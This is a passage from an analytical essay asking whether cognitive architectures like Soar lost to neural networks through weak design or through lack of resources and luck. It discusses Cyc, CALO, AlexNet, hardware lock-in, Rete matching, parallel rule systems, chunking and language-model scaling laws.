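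The study is weakest on its fifth question, the one most relevant to cognitive architectures. The scoring instructions list them at the low end of the scale, among the approaches that imitate human cognition. One of the two measures of agreement between the models was close to zero on this question, so the scores mean very little. The rise of learning in computer vision can't distinguish between the two hypotheses anyway, because vision researchers would have moved to neural networks once these worked well, whether or not Soar could have thrived with the same resources.

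*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) covers a wider range of fields: chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Differences in computing power accounted for 49 to 94 percent of the variation in performance. In chess, ten times more computation went with a gain of 242 Elo rating points, about half the gap between a master and a grandmaster. Correlations like these could arise because computing power and performance both rose over time. Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on experiments that practitioners ran, such as doubling a forecasting model's running time and checking whether the forecast improved.

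Their weather data cover hand-built systems, though they did not compare these with learned ones. The forecasting models solve equations that people wrote for physical quantities such as temperature, pressure and wind. The US weather agency increased its computing power nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017, and the average error in its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with an improvement of about a third of a degree. These hand-built models kept gaining from computation for decades, so Soar's being hand-built doesn't by itself show that it could not have done the same.

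## Did cognitive architectures lose for want of resources or through bad luck?

Deep learning now has far more money and computing power than any cognitive architecture ever had. Hooker cites an estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost more than $12 million, and the leading models of 2026 are much larger. We can't infer from this gap why the architectures lost, because funders put money into whatever is already working. A shortage of resources can explain the defeat only if it came first. We therefore need to look at the years before 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the best-known image recognition contest by a wide margin and turned much of the field towards deep learning.

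### What each side had before 2012

Soar was a large project by academic standards. *In Search of Insight* (Rosenbloom, 2025), a memoir by one of Soar's three founders, describes a community of more than a hundred researchers by the early 1990s, spread across several universities and continents. Soar's builders then took on a big, well-funded effort to create simulated pilots and commanders for military training. But the computers were small. Around 1980, Rosenbloom wrote a tournament-winning program for the board game Othello on a machine considered large at the time. The machine had a little over two megabytes of memory and ran fewer than two million instructions a second.

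Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984, is the clearest case of sustained effort on hand-built AI. It is a store of handwritten knowledge with software that reasons over it, so it isn't a cognitive architecture. But it was an attempt to write down common sense, which Laird listed among the things Soar lacked. People typed in, for example, that an apple is not bigger than a person (*An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, MIT Technology Review, 2016).

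Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported that a "person-century" of work had produced about a million handwritten axioms. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, put the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That comes to $100,000 per person-year, roughly what a skilled employee costs, so nearly all the money must have gone on people rather than computers.

Lenat expected Cyc to begin learning by itself from ordinary text once people had entered enough knowledge. If it had, each person-year should have yielded far more. The project added about 10,000 axioms per person-year up to 1995 and, going by Liu's totals, about 15,000 assertions per person-year after that. The two counts may not cover exactly the same kinds of entry, but a 50% increase over three decades is far smaller than the takeoff Lenat predicted.

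Cyc also got roughly the labour its founder had asked for. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take at least 1,000 person-years and probably twice that, and in 2016 he spoke to MIT Technology Review of "the doneness of Cyc". This counts against the idea that hand-built AI only needed enough people to write the rules. It doesn't show what an architecture like Soar would do with so much knowledge, since Cyc lacked Soar's way of choosing actions and learning from impasses. Rosenbloom, who built the architecture Sigma after leaving Soar, admitted that one of Sigma's biggest misses was that nobody tried to combine it with a major knowledge graph, a large database of linked facts.

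CALO, a software assistant for office and military work, is harder to classify. In July 2003 the US defence research agency announced $22 million for the first phase of a five-year contract with the research institute SRI (DARPA 2003). Another $7 million went to Carnegie Mellon University for a companion project. SRI's *Artificial intelligence* gives a total of $150 million and more than 300 researchers, but does not make clear whether these figures cover CALO alone or the whole programme it belonged to. SRI's *Siri* calls the programme "the largest-known AI project in U.S. history".

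MIT Technology Review's *Software That Learns from Users* (2007) describes groups at 25 universities and companies each working on pieces of CALO, with machine learning among their methods. They did not start from one fixed design for a mind. The universities where Laird and Rosenbloom worked were both subcontractors, but that doesn't make CALO a Soar project. Its best-known descendant is Siri, the voice assistant Apple bought in 2010. CALO's budget shows that funders in the 2000s would still pay for ambitious "cognitive" systems, but it is much weaker evidence of what a cognitive architecture could do with that money.

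The neural network researchers who eventually won appear to have had modest resources compared with these projects. In 2004 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, to launch a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. CIFAR (2024) now credits the programme with helping to change opinion about neural networks. Hinton told the University of Toronto that its members discussed unpublished ideas in a "relatively small group of people". Ilya Sutskever, who worked in Hinton's lab in the early 2000s, told Toronto Life magazine that he remembered about ten students there. Jobs and funding were scarce in the field at that time.

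AlexNet came out of this lab. Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it in less than a week on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two gaming graphics cards.

The ledger below puts these projects side by side. "Unknown" marks figures not established here.

| Project | Kind of system | People | Money | Compute and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soar, 1980s and 1990s | Cognitive architecture | Over 100 researchers by the early 1990s | Military funding in the 1990s, total unknown | Unknown |
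| ACT-R | Cognitive architecture | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sigma, from the late 2000s | Cognitive architecture | A small group | About a decade of US Army funding, total unknown | Unknown |
| Cyc, from 1984 | Hand-built knowledge base | About 2,000 person-years | About $200 million | About 30 million assertions, compute unknown |
| CALO, from 2003 | Mixed hand-built and learning components | Possibly over 300 researchers | $22 million for the first phase, possibly $150 million in all | Unknown |
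| Hinton's lab, early 2000s | Neural networks | About 10 students | Unknown | Unknown |
| CIFAR programme, from 2004 | Neural networks | A "relatively small group" | Unknown | Unknown |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Neural network | 3 authors | Unknown | 2 graphics cards, 1.2 million images |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Neural network | Unknown | Over $12 million for training (estimate) | Unknown |
| Leading models, 2025–26 | Neural networks | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

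### Did neural networks win from a poorer position?

On these figures, neural networks had no more resources than cognitive architectures before their breakthrough, and may well have had fewer. Soar had ten times as many researchers in the early 1990s as Hinton's lab had students a decade later. But this compares a whole community with a single lab. Other groups were also working on neural networks, and the publication counts discussed earlier include tens of thousands of papers on them. The largest budgets in the table belong to Cyc and CALO, neither of which is strictly a cognitive architecture. Grant totals are missing for the projects that matter most on both sides.

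Even so, the heavy spending on neural networks came after they had shown results, which is a problem for the view that cognitive architectures lost because richer rivals outspent them. Much of the spending gap after 2012 looks like a mediator, in the sense used earlier.

The timing is weaker evidence against the resource hypothesis itself, which concerns what the architectures would have done with deep learning's later resources. A design might achieve little with a hundred researchers and a great deal with ten thousand. But one could say this about almost any failed project, so the claim needs independent support, such as steady improvement as the project grew. Cyc grew about thirtyfold after 1995 without the gains Lenat had hoped for.

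Neural networks also benefited from having results that were easier to demonstrate. AlexNet could win a contest by naming the objects in photographs, whereas cognitive architectures had no agreed measure of success. Rosenbloom complains that work on the whole mind is harder to test with controlled experiments, and that it doesn't lead to narrow applications that pay as well. Neural network researchers could therefore produce a convincing demonstration with a small sum, while spending the same amount on an architecture might have led to real progress that funders couldn't see.

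### Borrowed chips and borrowed data

These spending figures also leave out resources that neural network researchers used but did not fund. Companies developed graphics processing units (GPUs) for video games and films, and researchers began training neural networks on them in the 2000s. Hooker puts the cost of developing a new generation of chip at $30 million to $80 million, or 15 to 40 percent of what Cyc's backers spent in forty years. Hinton's students benefited from that investment for the retail price of a graphics card.

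In 2012 a group at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with only two CPU cores and four GPUs. The photographs used to train AlexNet were also a by-product, because people had put them on the web for their own reasons. ImageNet's creators didn't have to take the photographs, though they did have to gather them and pay online workers to label them.

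So neural network researchers had more resources than their grants suggest. But the chips and the web were available to everyone, and helped only neural network researchers because only their methods were suited to them. Laird's group could have bought the same graphics cards in 2010, and presumably didn't because Soar had no obvious use for them.

Hooker calls this the hardware lottery, in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. An ordinary processor fetches data from memory through a single channel and carries out instructions more or less one at a time. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which involves a vast number of simple calculations that can be done at once. Moving data to and from memory limited how fast ordinary processors could do this, which made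 networks with many layers impractical. GPUs could do the calculations in parallel because they were built to draw images, which involves similar work.

Before that, the available hardware and software had favoured symbolic AI. LISP and Prolog, the dominant programming languages of AI until the mid-1990s, handled logical expressions well but were clumsy for neural networks. Several special-purpose machines of the 1980s, such as the Connection Machine and those of Japan's Fifth Generation project, also favoured these languages. Soar was first written in LISP. Hooker argues that symbolic AI's long popularity owed much to its fit with these languages and machines.

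If the lottery explains why cognitive architectures fell, it must also explain part of why they rose. Their builders had the better tools for most of the 1980s, and neural network researchers had them from the late 2000s. Only the neural network researchers achieved a breakthrough while they had the advantage. That favours the design hypothesis, but only slightly, because the architects had their advantage when computers were much less powerful. Microprocessors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010.

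The match between neural networks and GPUs is also unlikely to have been pure luck. Researchers were already arguing in the early 1980s that neural networks would need massively parallel hardware, and they turned out to be right when the games industry happened to supply it. The timing of the breakthrough was lucky, but neural networks were designed in a way that let them use parallel hardware. A defender of cognitive architectures would have to name other hardware that could have helped them as much. Engineers did build special machines for running production rules, and the performance of those machines is better evidence than the history of the GPU.

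The hardware lottery complicates any future attempt to give both sides the same resources. Hooker describes capsule networks, a type of vision network with some unusual operations, which run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on chips tuned for standard neural networks. A Soar project with a modern data centre could easily have the same problem. Even if both sides spent the same amount on hardware, Soar would then be running on machines designed for neural networks.

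### How a worse option can win

Luck could also have played a part in researchers' choices. A young scientist joins the approach that has the best software, the most colleagues and the most jobs, and by joining makes it a little more attractive to the next person. Economists call this effect increasing returns, and W. Brian Arthur showed how it can leave everyone with the worse of two technologies.

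Liebowitz and Margolis reprint a simple example in their encyclopedia entry on the subject, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*. It comes from Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Two technologies, A and B, become more valuable as more people adopt them. If *n* people have already chosen a technology, the next person to choose it gets:

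- 10 + 0.1*n* from A
- 4 + 0.3*n* from B

The first person would get 10 from A and 4 from B, so they pick A. The second would get 10.1 from A but still only 4 from B, which doesn't improve because nobody uses it, so they pick A too. After a hundred people have chosen A, the next one gets 20 from it, but would have got 34 from B if those hundred had all chosen B instead. The two technologies are equally good at 30 adopters each, and B is better beyond that, but nobody acting alone has a reason to be the first to choose B.

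A wins every time in this example, so luck plays no part. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) adds luck by having two types of adopter arrive in random order. Suppose half of all new researchers value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adoption adds 0.5 to a technology's value. While A and B have close to the same number of adopters, everyone follows their own taste. But once A is five adopters ahead, its lead is worth 2.5 points, which outweighs the 2-point preference for B. From then on, even researchers who prefer B's design choose A, so B gets no more recruits.

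Until that happens, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. On average, one side gets five ahead after only 25 arrivals. If A is two ahead early on, it already has a 70 percent chance of taking over the whole field. The two technologies are equally good in this version, so even an observer who knew everything about their merits could not predict the winner.

Arthur concluded that the past should contain many abandoned technologies that would have been as good as the winners, or better, with equal development. One of his examples is the steam car. He thought that in North America between 1896 and 1898, one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars of the day, and that manufacturers built on this small lead until nobody could catch up.

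Someone who thinks cognitive architectures were unlucky would compare them to the steam car, or technology B, which was slow to show results but would have been better in the end if enough people had worked on it. But the same numbers also fit Sutton's view with the roles reversed, so that built-in knowledge is A, which is ahead at first, and general methods are B. Arthur's model shows how either could happen, so choosing between them requires evidence of how fast each approach actually improved.

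### Does the return of neural networks count against lock-in?

In Arthur's simple model, a technology that has fallen far enough behind never recovers, but neural networks came back after decades out of favour. Lock-in in AI therefore can't be as permanent as it is in the model, which makes it harder to explain the decline of cognitive architectures by lock-in.

Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that harmful lock-in is common in markets. Arthur's example works only if nobody owns B, nobody can foresee how popular it will become, and the technology that is worse in the long run is better at first. A company that owned B could cut its price for early users and recover the money later. Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the favourite historical cases. The Betamax video format had a two-year head start over VHS and still lost, because VHS tapes could hold a whole film. The Dvorak keyboard owes much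 of its reputation for superiority to a Navy study that August Dvorak supervised.

Their reply is weaker when applied to academic research. Nobody owned the idea of a cognitive architecture, so nobody could sell it cheaply to graduate students in the hope of profiting when general AI arrived. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves say that less is known about lock-in outside markets. Today, companies with a commercial interest in AI could act as B's owner, but in 1990 a funding agency would have had to do so.

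The amount of support needed would have depended on when the agency stepped in. In the numerical example, a patron who backs B from the start must add a total of 63 points to the payoffs of the first 20 adopters for B to win. If the patron waits until a hundred people have adopted A, it must add about 435 points across 54 adopters. Patronage like CIFAR's support for neural networks is therefore much more effective early on. The example also suggests that a rival to deep learning would need far more support today than neural networks needed in 2004.

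A change in the technologies themselves can also break a lock-in, without any patron. Suppose that cheaper chips raise the starting value of B from 4 to 21. The next person will then choose B, even though a hundred others use A. Liebowitz and Margolis explain the history of computer operating systems this way. The Macintosh's graphical interface needed about fifteen times as much computing power to update the screen as the text interface of its rival, DOS. Most people bought the cheaper DOS systems while memory was expensive, and the graphical design took over when memory became cheap.

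This fits neural networks well. For decades they were too expensive to run, and they took over when computing became cheaper. Researchers who avoided them in 1990 may have been making a sensible choice for the machines they had, in which case the long neglect wasn't much of a lock-in.

Computing became cheaper for cognitive architectures too, but they did not come back as neural networks did. Their supporters persisted, and Laird's group has kept Soar going for more than forty years, which is longer than the gap between the neural network revival of the 1980s and AlexNet. This favours the design hypothesis, but the evidence is weaker because the new chips did not suit both approaches equally, and it is unclear whether Soar's builders tried to make their agents much bigger as machines improved.

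Neural networks' comeback also doesn't guarantee that the next neglected approach will recover. Chip makers now design their products around neural networks, whereas the general-purpose processors of 1990 didn't favour any one approach as strongly. Hooker expects this to make pursuing other approaches more expensive. Lock-in is therefore a more plausible explanation for why few people return to cognitive architectures today than for why people left them in the 1990s.

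### How the architects explain it

Rosenbloom's frank insider account of those years includes some bad luck. Allen Newell thought Soar so promising that he told Laird and Rosenbloom it was in the national interest for them to stay with him in Pittsburgh. Both left within about a year, Rosenbloom because he wanted to be back in California. Newell died in 1992, and the Soar group at Carnegie Mellon closed a few years later. Soar might have done better if Newell, its most influential founder, had lived another decade.

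But the crisis that Rosenbloom describes came when Soar had money. The military simulations of the 1990s succeeded, and at least some observers had the impression that people were flying the simulated aircraft. By the end of the project, Rosenbloom was burnt out and felt that Soar had reached a "dead end". He wanted an architecture in which a few simple mechanisms produce many abilities, and he could find no way to develop Soar further while keeping to that goal. He spent a sabbatical trying to model emotions in Soar, but produced little more than a model of frustration. He gave up research on cognitive architectures for ten years.

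More money of the same kind would probably not have helped. The funding was for building pilots, and Rosenbloom says his basic research was moribund by the time the work ended. A defender of the resource hypothesis can fairly say that Soar had plenty of money for applications but too little for fundamental research. But Rosenbloom describes the obstacle as a lack of ideas about where to go next, and a larger grant might not have supplied them.

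Laird responded to the same problem by dropping the requirement that each major ability have only one mechanism, and he added new memories and ways of learning. Rosenbloom gives an example of why this was necessary. Soar could learn facts with its original chunking mechanism, but only by stopping whatever else it was doing, and an agent needs to do both at once. Rosenbloom's dead end was therefore partly the result of his own standards of elegance, and Laird continued developing Soar without them.

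Of the projects in the memoir, Sigma comes closest to testing what steady funding could do. For about a decade, the US Army gave Rosenbloom's small group relatively stable support for basic research and let it take Sigma in whatever direction seemed best. The group replaced Soar's rules with a more general mathematical structure that could also handle probabilities and neural networks. Rosenbloom calls it one of the most productive decades of his career and still sees untapped potential in the design. But years of attempts to give Sigma a version of chunking failed, and Sigma did not restore the standing of cognitive architectures. Because the group was small, its experience is better evidence about stable funding than about large-scale funding.

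Rosenbloom attributes the whole field's change of direction partly to the limits of its designs and partly to resources. He says that the boom in knowledge-based AI ended as the limits of handcrafted symbolic knowledge became apparent, and that this led to the AI winter. He also says that neural networks didn't take off until massive data sets and the computers to train on them became available. He admits that researchers on cognitive architectures were slow to take up the deeper insights of the probabilistic methods that came in between. He warns that any such account deserves extra scepticism because it is put together after the event.

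He also blames a change in how AI researchers judged one another. In the early years, leading journals and conferences published exploratory work. Later they expected proofs and controlled experiments, which are hard to provide for an entire mind. Rosenbloom found it harder to get funding and had to publish in more obscure places. The change could have hurt a good design as easily as a bad one, so it would be a confounder, like the AI winter. But a field whose systems were clearly improving would have found the new standards easier to meet.

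Christian Lebiere, who works on ACT-R, introduces the memoir in a short editorial, *Special Issue on the Exploration of Cognitive Architectures* (Lebiere, 2025). He doesn't discuss money or computers. He concludes from Rosenbloom's career that researchers should stay committed to a problem without becoming too committed to one solution. Rosenbloom did this when he moved from Soar to Sigma. Lebiere says that people today too often believe in "silver bullet solutions", and he mentions how hard it is to work across established disciplines. Rosenbloom had run into this difficulty at Stanford, where the psychology department did not want to keep him, perhaps because his work wasn't close enough to experiments on people.

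The memoir's best example of an idea that came too early predates Soar. In the late 1970s Newell's group tried to build a rule-based system that would learn new tasks from instructions in English, so that nobody would have to program it. The project failed so completely that it produced only two papers, one announcing the plan and one looking back on it. Rosenbloom now thinks it was decades premature, and that large language models are to some extent a reincarnation of the idea. But they support the goal more than the method, because they learned to follow English instructions from an enormous amount of text, while Newell's group had meant to use rules.

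## Could cognitive architectures have used more compute?

Soar ran on ordinary processors for decades while they became a thousand times faster, so its builders got much more compute automatically. If the resource hypothesis is right, Soar agents should have been able to turn that extra compute into new abilities. They might have been unable to because the work did not divide well among many processors, or because there was too little useful work to do.

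### Where Soar's running time goes

At every step, Soar has to find the rules whose conditions hold in working memory, a process called matching. In *Parallel Implementation of OPS5 on the Encore Multiprocessor*, Gupta, Tambe and colleagues (1988) put matching at 90 percent of the running time in OPS5, an older rule language that uses the same matching method as Soar. In Soar, the share depends on the number of rules. Doorenbos (1995) measured seven Soar programs in *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*. Matching took between 23 and 52 percent of their time at first, and between 84 and 98 percent after each had learned at least 100,000 rules.

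Two toy rules, the first of which comes from Doorenbos, show why matching can be slow:

- **Rule 1:** If x is on y, y is left of z, and z is red, report a stack beside a red block.
- **Rule 2:** If x is on y, y is left of z, and z is blue, report a stack beside a blue block.

Suppose working memory contains nine facts. Block 1 lies across blocks 2 and 3, which both stand on the table (four facts). Block 2 is left of block 3, and block 3 is left of block 4 (two facts). Blocks 1 and 3 are red and block 2 is blue (three facts). To match a rule with three conditions, a simple program would try all 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 ways of assigning a fact to each condition, and it would have to try them all again whenever a fact changed.

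Soar uses a method called Rete (Latin for "net"), which Charles Forgy developed at Carnegie Mellon in the 1970s. Rete first makes a list of the facts that fit each condition taken alone. Here it finds four "on" facts, two "left of" facts, two "red" facts and one "blue" fact. It then combines the "on" and "left of" lists and keeps only the pairs in which y is the same block. Two pairs survive:

- Block 1 is on block 2, and block 2 is left of block 3.
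- Block 1 is on block 3, and block 3 is left of block 4.

Rete stores these pairs as partial matches. Both rules start with the same two conditions, so it does this work only once. Finally, it checks the colour of z. In the first pair, z is block 3, which is red, so Rule 1 matches. In the second pair, z is block 4, whose colour is unknown, so Rule 2 does not match.

Now suppose someone paints block 4 blue. Rete adds one fact to the "blue" list, compares it with the two stored pairs, and finds that Rule 2 matches. It doesn't look at Rule 1 or the other nine facts again. The method is fast because only a few facts usually change from one step to the next. It also leaves very little work to do at each step, which suits a small computer but makes it hard to use the full capacity of a large one.

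### What parallel hardware achieved

In simulations, Anoop Gupta of Carnegie Mellon found that parallel computers ran rule-based programs about 10 times faster, according to the abstract of his talk, which Gerlach (1986) circulated in *Seminar*. Researchers had expected them to run 100 to 1,000 times faster. In the early 1980s, rule-based programs had seemed well suited to parallel computers because each rule could have its own processor.

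Gupta, Forgy and Newell published the same conclusion in 1989 and gave three causes. Each change to working memory affects only a few rules. Those rules need very different amounts of work. And a program makes only a few changes before it has to wait for all the matching to finish so it can decide what to do next.

An example with invented numbers shows how these limits combine. A program has 1,000 rules and runs on 1,000 processors, and a change to working memory affects 30 of the rules. Matching takes 1 millisecond for 29 of them and 10 milliseconds for the last. A single processor would take 39 milliseconds. The parallel machine takes 10, because it can't move on until the slowest rule is matched, so it is only 3.9 times faster. If the program makes three such changes at once, the machine does 117 milliseconds of work in the same 10 milliseconds, and the speed-up rises to 11.7. At least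 910 processors are still idle. A hundredfold speed-up would require about 26 simultaneous changes.

Gupta therefore split the matching of each rule into tasks of 50 to 100 machine instructions, so that several processors could work on a slow rule at once. In simulation, a machine with 32 to 64 processors ran programs 5 to 27 times faster than the best single-processor method.

Gupta and colleagues also built a working version on a computer with 16 processors, each of which ran about 0.75 million instructions a second. Their best result was a 12.4-fold speed-up in matching with 13 processes, but the speed-up varied greatly between programs. With one way of organising the tasks, a Rubik's cube solver ran 11.4 times faster and a circuit-design program with 637 rules ran 8.2 times faster. A tournament-scheduling program never exceeded a 2.7-fold speed-up until the researchers used their knowledge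 of the task to rewrite two of its rules, which raised the speed-up to 5.1-fold.

A speed-up of 12.4 from 13 processes is close to perfect, so this machine was too small to show the limit for the best program. The evidence for a general limit of about tenfold came mainly from the simulations. But the measured speed-ups apply only to matching. If matching takes 90 percent of the time and becomes 12.4 times faster, and nothing else changes, the whole program becomes only 5.8 times faster. Better software helped as much as the extra processors did. Rewriting OPS5 from Lisp into C and machine code had already made it 10 to 20 times faster on a single processor.

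Dividing the task worked better than dividing the matching. Around 1990 Wilson Harvey, Milind Tambe and others at Carnegie Mellon ran SPAM, a rule-based program that interprets aerial photographs, with different processors handling separate parts of the analysis. It ran more than 12 times faster on 14 processors, and they thought speed-ups of 50 to 100 times were achievable. They also expected parallel matching to multiply these gains. If they were right, the original hope of a 100-fold to 1,000-fold speed-up was not absurd for this kind of program.

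Others had similar experiences. In *Parallelism in the Execution of a Routine Knowledge Rule System* (1986), Boulanger reported a substantial speed-up for a different kind of rule-based program. In *Decomposition Abstraction in Parallel Rule Languages* (1995), Wu judged that more than a decade of work on parallel matching and on firing several rules at once had failed to produce satisfactory performance, but that using knowledge of the application allowed much more parallelism.

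In Wu's work, human knowledge made a system better at using computation, which is in tension with Sutton's claim that it makes systems worse at this. But someone had to work out how to divide each application. That is practical for photographs with many separate regions, but much harder for an agent whose next decision depends on its last one.

The tenfold limit is therefore only moderately strong evidence for the design hypothesis. Gupta and colleagues expected more parallelism in Soar than in OPS5, and Soar fires its rules in parallel, which should produce more changes per step. The limit also concerns only how fast one agent can run on many processors, not what an agent could do with one very fast processor, which the computer industry later supplied.

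### Could Soar handle far more rules?

An agent with the breadth of a human mind would presumably need an enormous number of rules. Acharya, who worked on matching methods, wrote that models of human cognition would need orders of magnitude more rules to explain a wide range of phenomena. Chunking could supply these rules, but in the late 1980s many machine-learning researchers believed that learning so many would be self-defeating.

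They worried about the utility problem, the slowdown that occurs when learned rules take more time to check than they save. If learning halves the number of steps in a task but makes each step take three times as long, the task takes 50 percent longer. A single rule can also cause a severe slowdown. If a rule looks for a route along eight successive roads, and five roads lead out of every town, Rete may have to store 5⁸, or about 390,000, partial matches for that rule alone. Researchers found ways to prevent such rules by restricting how a program could describe its situation, but a large number of rules that were each quick to check could still add up to a large slowdown.

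Robert Doorenbos, a doctoral student of Newell's, tested how Soar performed as it learned thousands of rules. *Learning 10,000 Chunks* (Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell, 1992) describes Dispatcher-Soar, a program that works out how to get messages to the right people in an organisation of 61. The program started with 1,819 rules and learned 10,112 more while solving 200 problems. The time per decision rose by a little over a third, from 1.28 seconds to about 1.75, but the number of decisions needed to solve ten separate test problems fell by a factor of seven, which more than made up for the slower decisions.

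The next experiments were less encouraging at first. Doorenbos (1993), in *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules*, extended one program to 113,938 learned rules, more than any earlier AI system had learned. At this scale, Rete slowed down roughly in proportion to the number of rules. Each change to working memory also affected more and more rules, whereas the research on parallel machines had found that each change affected only a few.

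This finally gave parallel hardware a lot of work to share out, but nearly all of it was pointless. In the toy example, if 10,000 rules have different beginnings but all end with "z is red", Rete visits all 10,000 whenever a block turns red. It compares the new fact with each rule's stored partial matches, although most rules have none. In the seven programs of Doorenbos's thesis, a change to working memory caused about 6,300 such visits on average, and only about 14 of them could find a match.

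Doorenbos's solution, called Rete/UL, disconnects a rule from a list of facts while the rule has nothing to compare them with, and reconnects it when it does. It also disconnects a rule from its partial matches while the list of facts is empty. This reduced the pointless visits from about 6,300 per change to less than one. With 100,000 rules, matching became about 126 times faster on average. One program grew past a million rules without matching becoming significantly slower.

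The table compares each program's performance on a set of test problems before and after it had learned at least 100,000 rules.

| Program | Task | Steps needed after learning | Total time with basic Rete | Total time with Rete/UL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembler | Assembling circuit boards | 22 times fewer | 2.0 times slower | 4.3 times faster |
| Dispatcher | Sending messages | 6.0 times fewer | 1.4 times slower | 3.4 times faster |
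| Merle | Scheduling a windshield factory | 1.8 times fewer | 11 times slower | 1.5 times faster |
| Sched | Scheduling two machines | 2.3 times fewer | 16 times slower | 1.3 times faster |
| SCA-Fixed | Learning categories | 2.3 times fewer | 49 times slower | 1.2 times slower |
| SCA-Random | Learning categories | 1.2 times fewer | 40 times slower | 2.1 times slower |
| Radar | Classifying aircraft | 1.2 times more | 40 times slower | 4.7 times slower |

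With basic Rete, all seven programs slowed down as they learned. With Rete/UL, the four programs that were meant to speed up by learning did so. The other three learned to classify things more accurately, so a mild slowdown was acceptable. The utility problem was therefore largely a software problem, and one student's thesis removed most of it. Soar proved able to hold 100,000 rules, contrary to what one might have concluded in 1990.

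But Rete/UL also shows how little computation Soar needed. Even with 100,000 rules, a change to working memory now created only about 15 small pieces of work. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 grids of numbers, an ordinary operation in a neural network, produces a million results that a computer can calculate independently of one another. Because Soar ran well on a single workstation, its builders had little reason to ask for anything bigger, which is what the mediator account of the resource gap would predict.

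### What the extra rules bought

The programs in the table did the same jobs after learning 100,000 rules as before. Apart from Assembler, none cut its steps by more than a factor of six. Assembler's 22-fold gain was on test problems it had already seen in training. That was a fair test for a program meant to build many copies of one circuit board, but it is little evidence of how the program would do on new tasks.

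Dispatcher was tested with both a small and a large number of learned rules, which allows a rough comparison. In 1992 the number of steps it needed fell with practice according to a power law, in which each doubling of practice divides the steps by the same factor. It improved sevenfold over 200 problems, so it would have improved roughly 25-fold over 6,550 problems if the pattern had continued. By 1995 Dispatcher had solved 6,550 problems and learned over eleven times as many rules, but it had improved only sixfold. The test problems were different, and Doorenbos and colleagues had deliberately included hard ones in 1992, which may have left more room for improvement. Still, there is no sign that the additional 100,000 rules made Dispatcher much better.

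Many learned rules never helped. In the first Dispatcher experiment, only 10.3 percent of the rules learned on one problem ever helped with a later one. Doorenbos and colleagues point out that rules from the last problems had little chance to be useful, and that some rules never fired because a more general one dealt with the situation first. But Kennedy and De Jong (2003), in *Characteristics of Long-term Learning in Soar*, found a similar pattern in a physics program, a category learner and a simulated tank, where between 46 and 58 percent of the learned rules were ever used.

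Kennedy and De Jong also argued that Doorenbos had not eliminated the utility problem, because additional rules give a program more options to consider as well as more conditions to check. When they had the tank delete any learned rule that it hadn't used for 5,000 decisions, it took significantly less time to carry out 10,000 actions. Newell had wanted Soar to keep everything it learned, but this program, at least, worked better when it deleted unused rules.

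Soar and ACT-R stopped learning new rules when the set of possible problems was small. A puzzle with four blocks has 5,329 possible problems. Kennedy and De Jong ran Soar on random samples of them five times, and it never learned a new rule after the 76th problem. Kennedy and Trafton (2006), in *Long-Term Symbolic Learning in Soar and ACT-R*, found the same with a simpler puzzle. Soar learned its last rule on problem 15. ACT-R, whose rules referred to particular blocks, learned its last on problem 1,751, and it also slowed down as it kept learning.

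Soar's tendency to stop learning early is partly a strength, because its rules were general enough to cover thousands of problems after a few dozen examples, while neural networks usually need far more examples. But once Soar has learned everything chunking can extract from a task, running it longer teaches it nothing more. It kept learning at a steady rate only when experimenters kept supplying new problems.

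### Why chunking mainly makes Soar faster

Soar resolves an impasse using rules it already has. Chunking then traces which facts the result depended on and makes them the conditions of a new rule. In principle Soar could work out the result again without the new rule, so the rule only makes it faster. Speed can matter a great deal, since a program that needs a century to solve a problem is no use in practice. But chunking alone can't add anything that doesn't follow from the rules and facts Soar already has.

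Learning a new fact through chunking is awkward. Suppose someone tells a Soar program that Ann works in marketing, and the program copies this statement into its result. Because the result depended on hearing the statement, chunking makes hearing it a condition of the new rule. The rule becomes "if someone says that Ann works in marketing, recall that Ann works in marketing", which is useless when someone later asks where Ann works.

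Rosenbloom, Laird and Newell found a way round this in the late 1980s, called data chunking. The program puts together possible statements about Ann from words it already has. It uses what it was told only to choose among them, and chunking leaves such choices out of the new rule's conditions. The rule can then produce "marketing" when the question is about Ann. Dispatcher used a related technique to memorise answers from its database. It learned 38 percent of its first 10,112 rules this way, and solved 42 of its 200 problems without consulting the database.

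So chunking could add facts, and the category learners in the table used it to generalise from examples. But in each case a programmer had to arrange the substate so that chunking, a mechanism for saving deductions, could be used for something else. Laird later added a separate memory for facts and reinforcement learning, so it would be unfair to judge the current Soar by chunking alone.

### Is there a scaling curve for an architecture?

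Developers of language models can predict fairly accurately what a larger model will gain from more compute. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI found that some of the published constants were wrong, and estimated new ones:

L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

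L is the model's average error in predicting text, N is the number of adjustable settings in the network, and D is the number of words or word fragments in the training data. The first term is the error that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. The other two terms shrink as the network and the data grow.

The formula predicts an error of about 2.53 for a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens of text. Making both numbers ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much compute and lowers the predicted error to 2.13. This removes more than half of the avoidable error without developers having to write any new rules.

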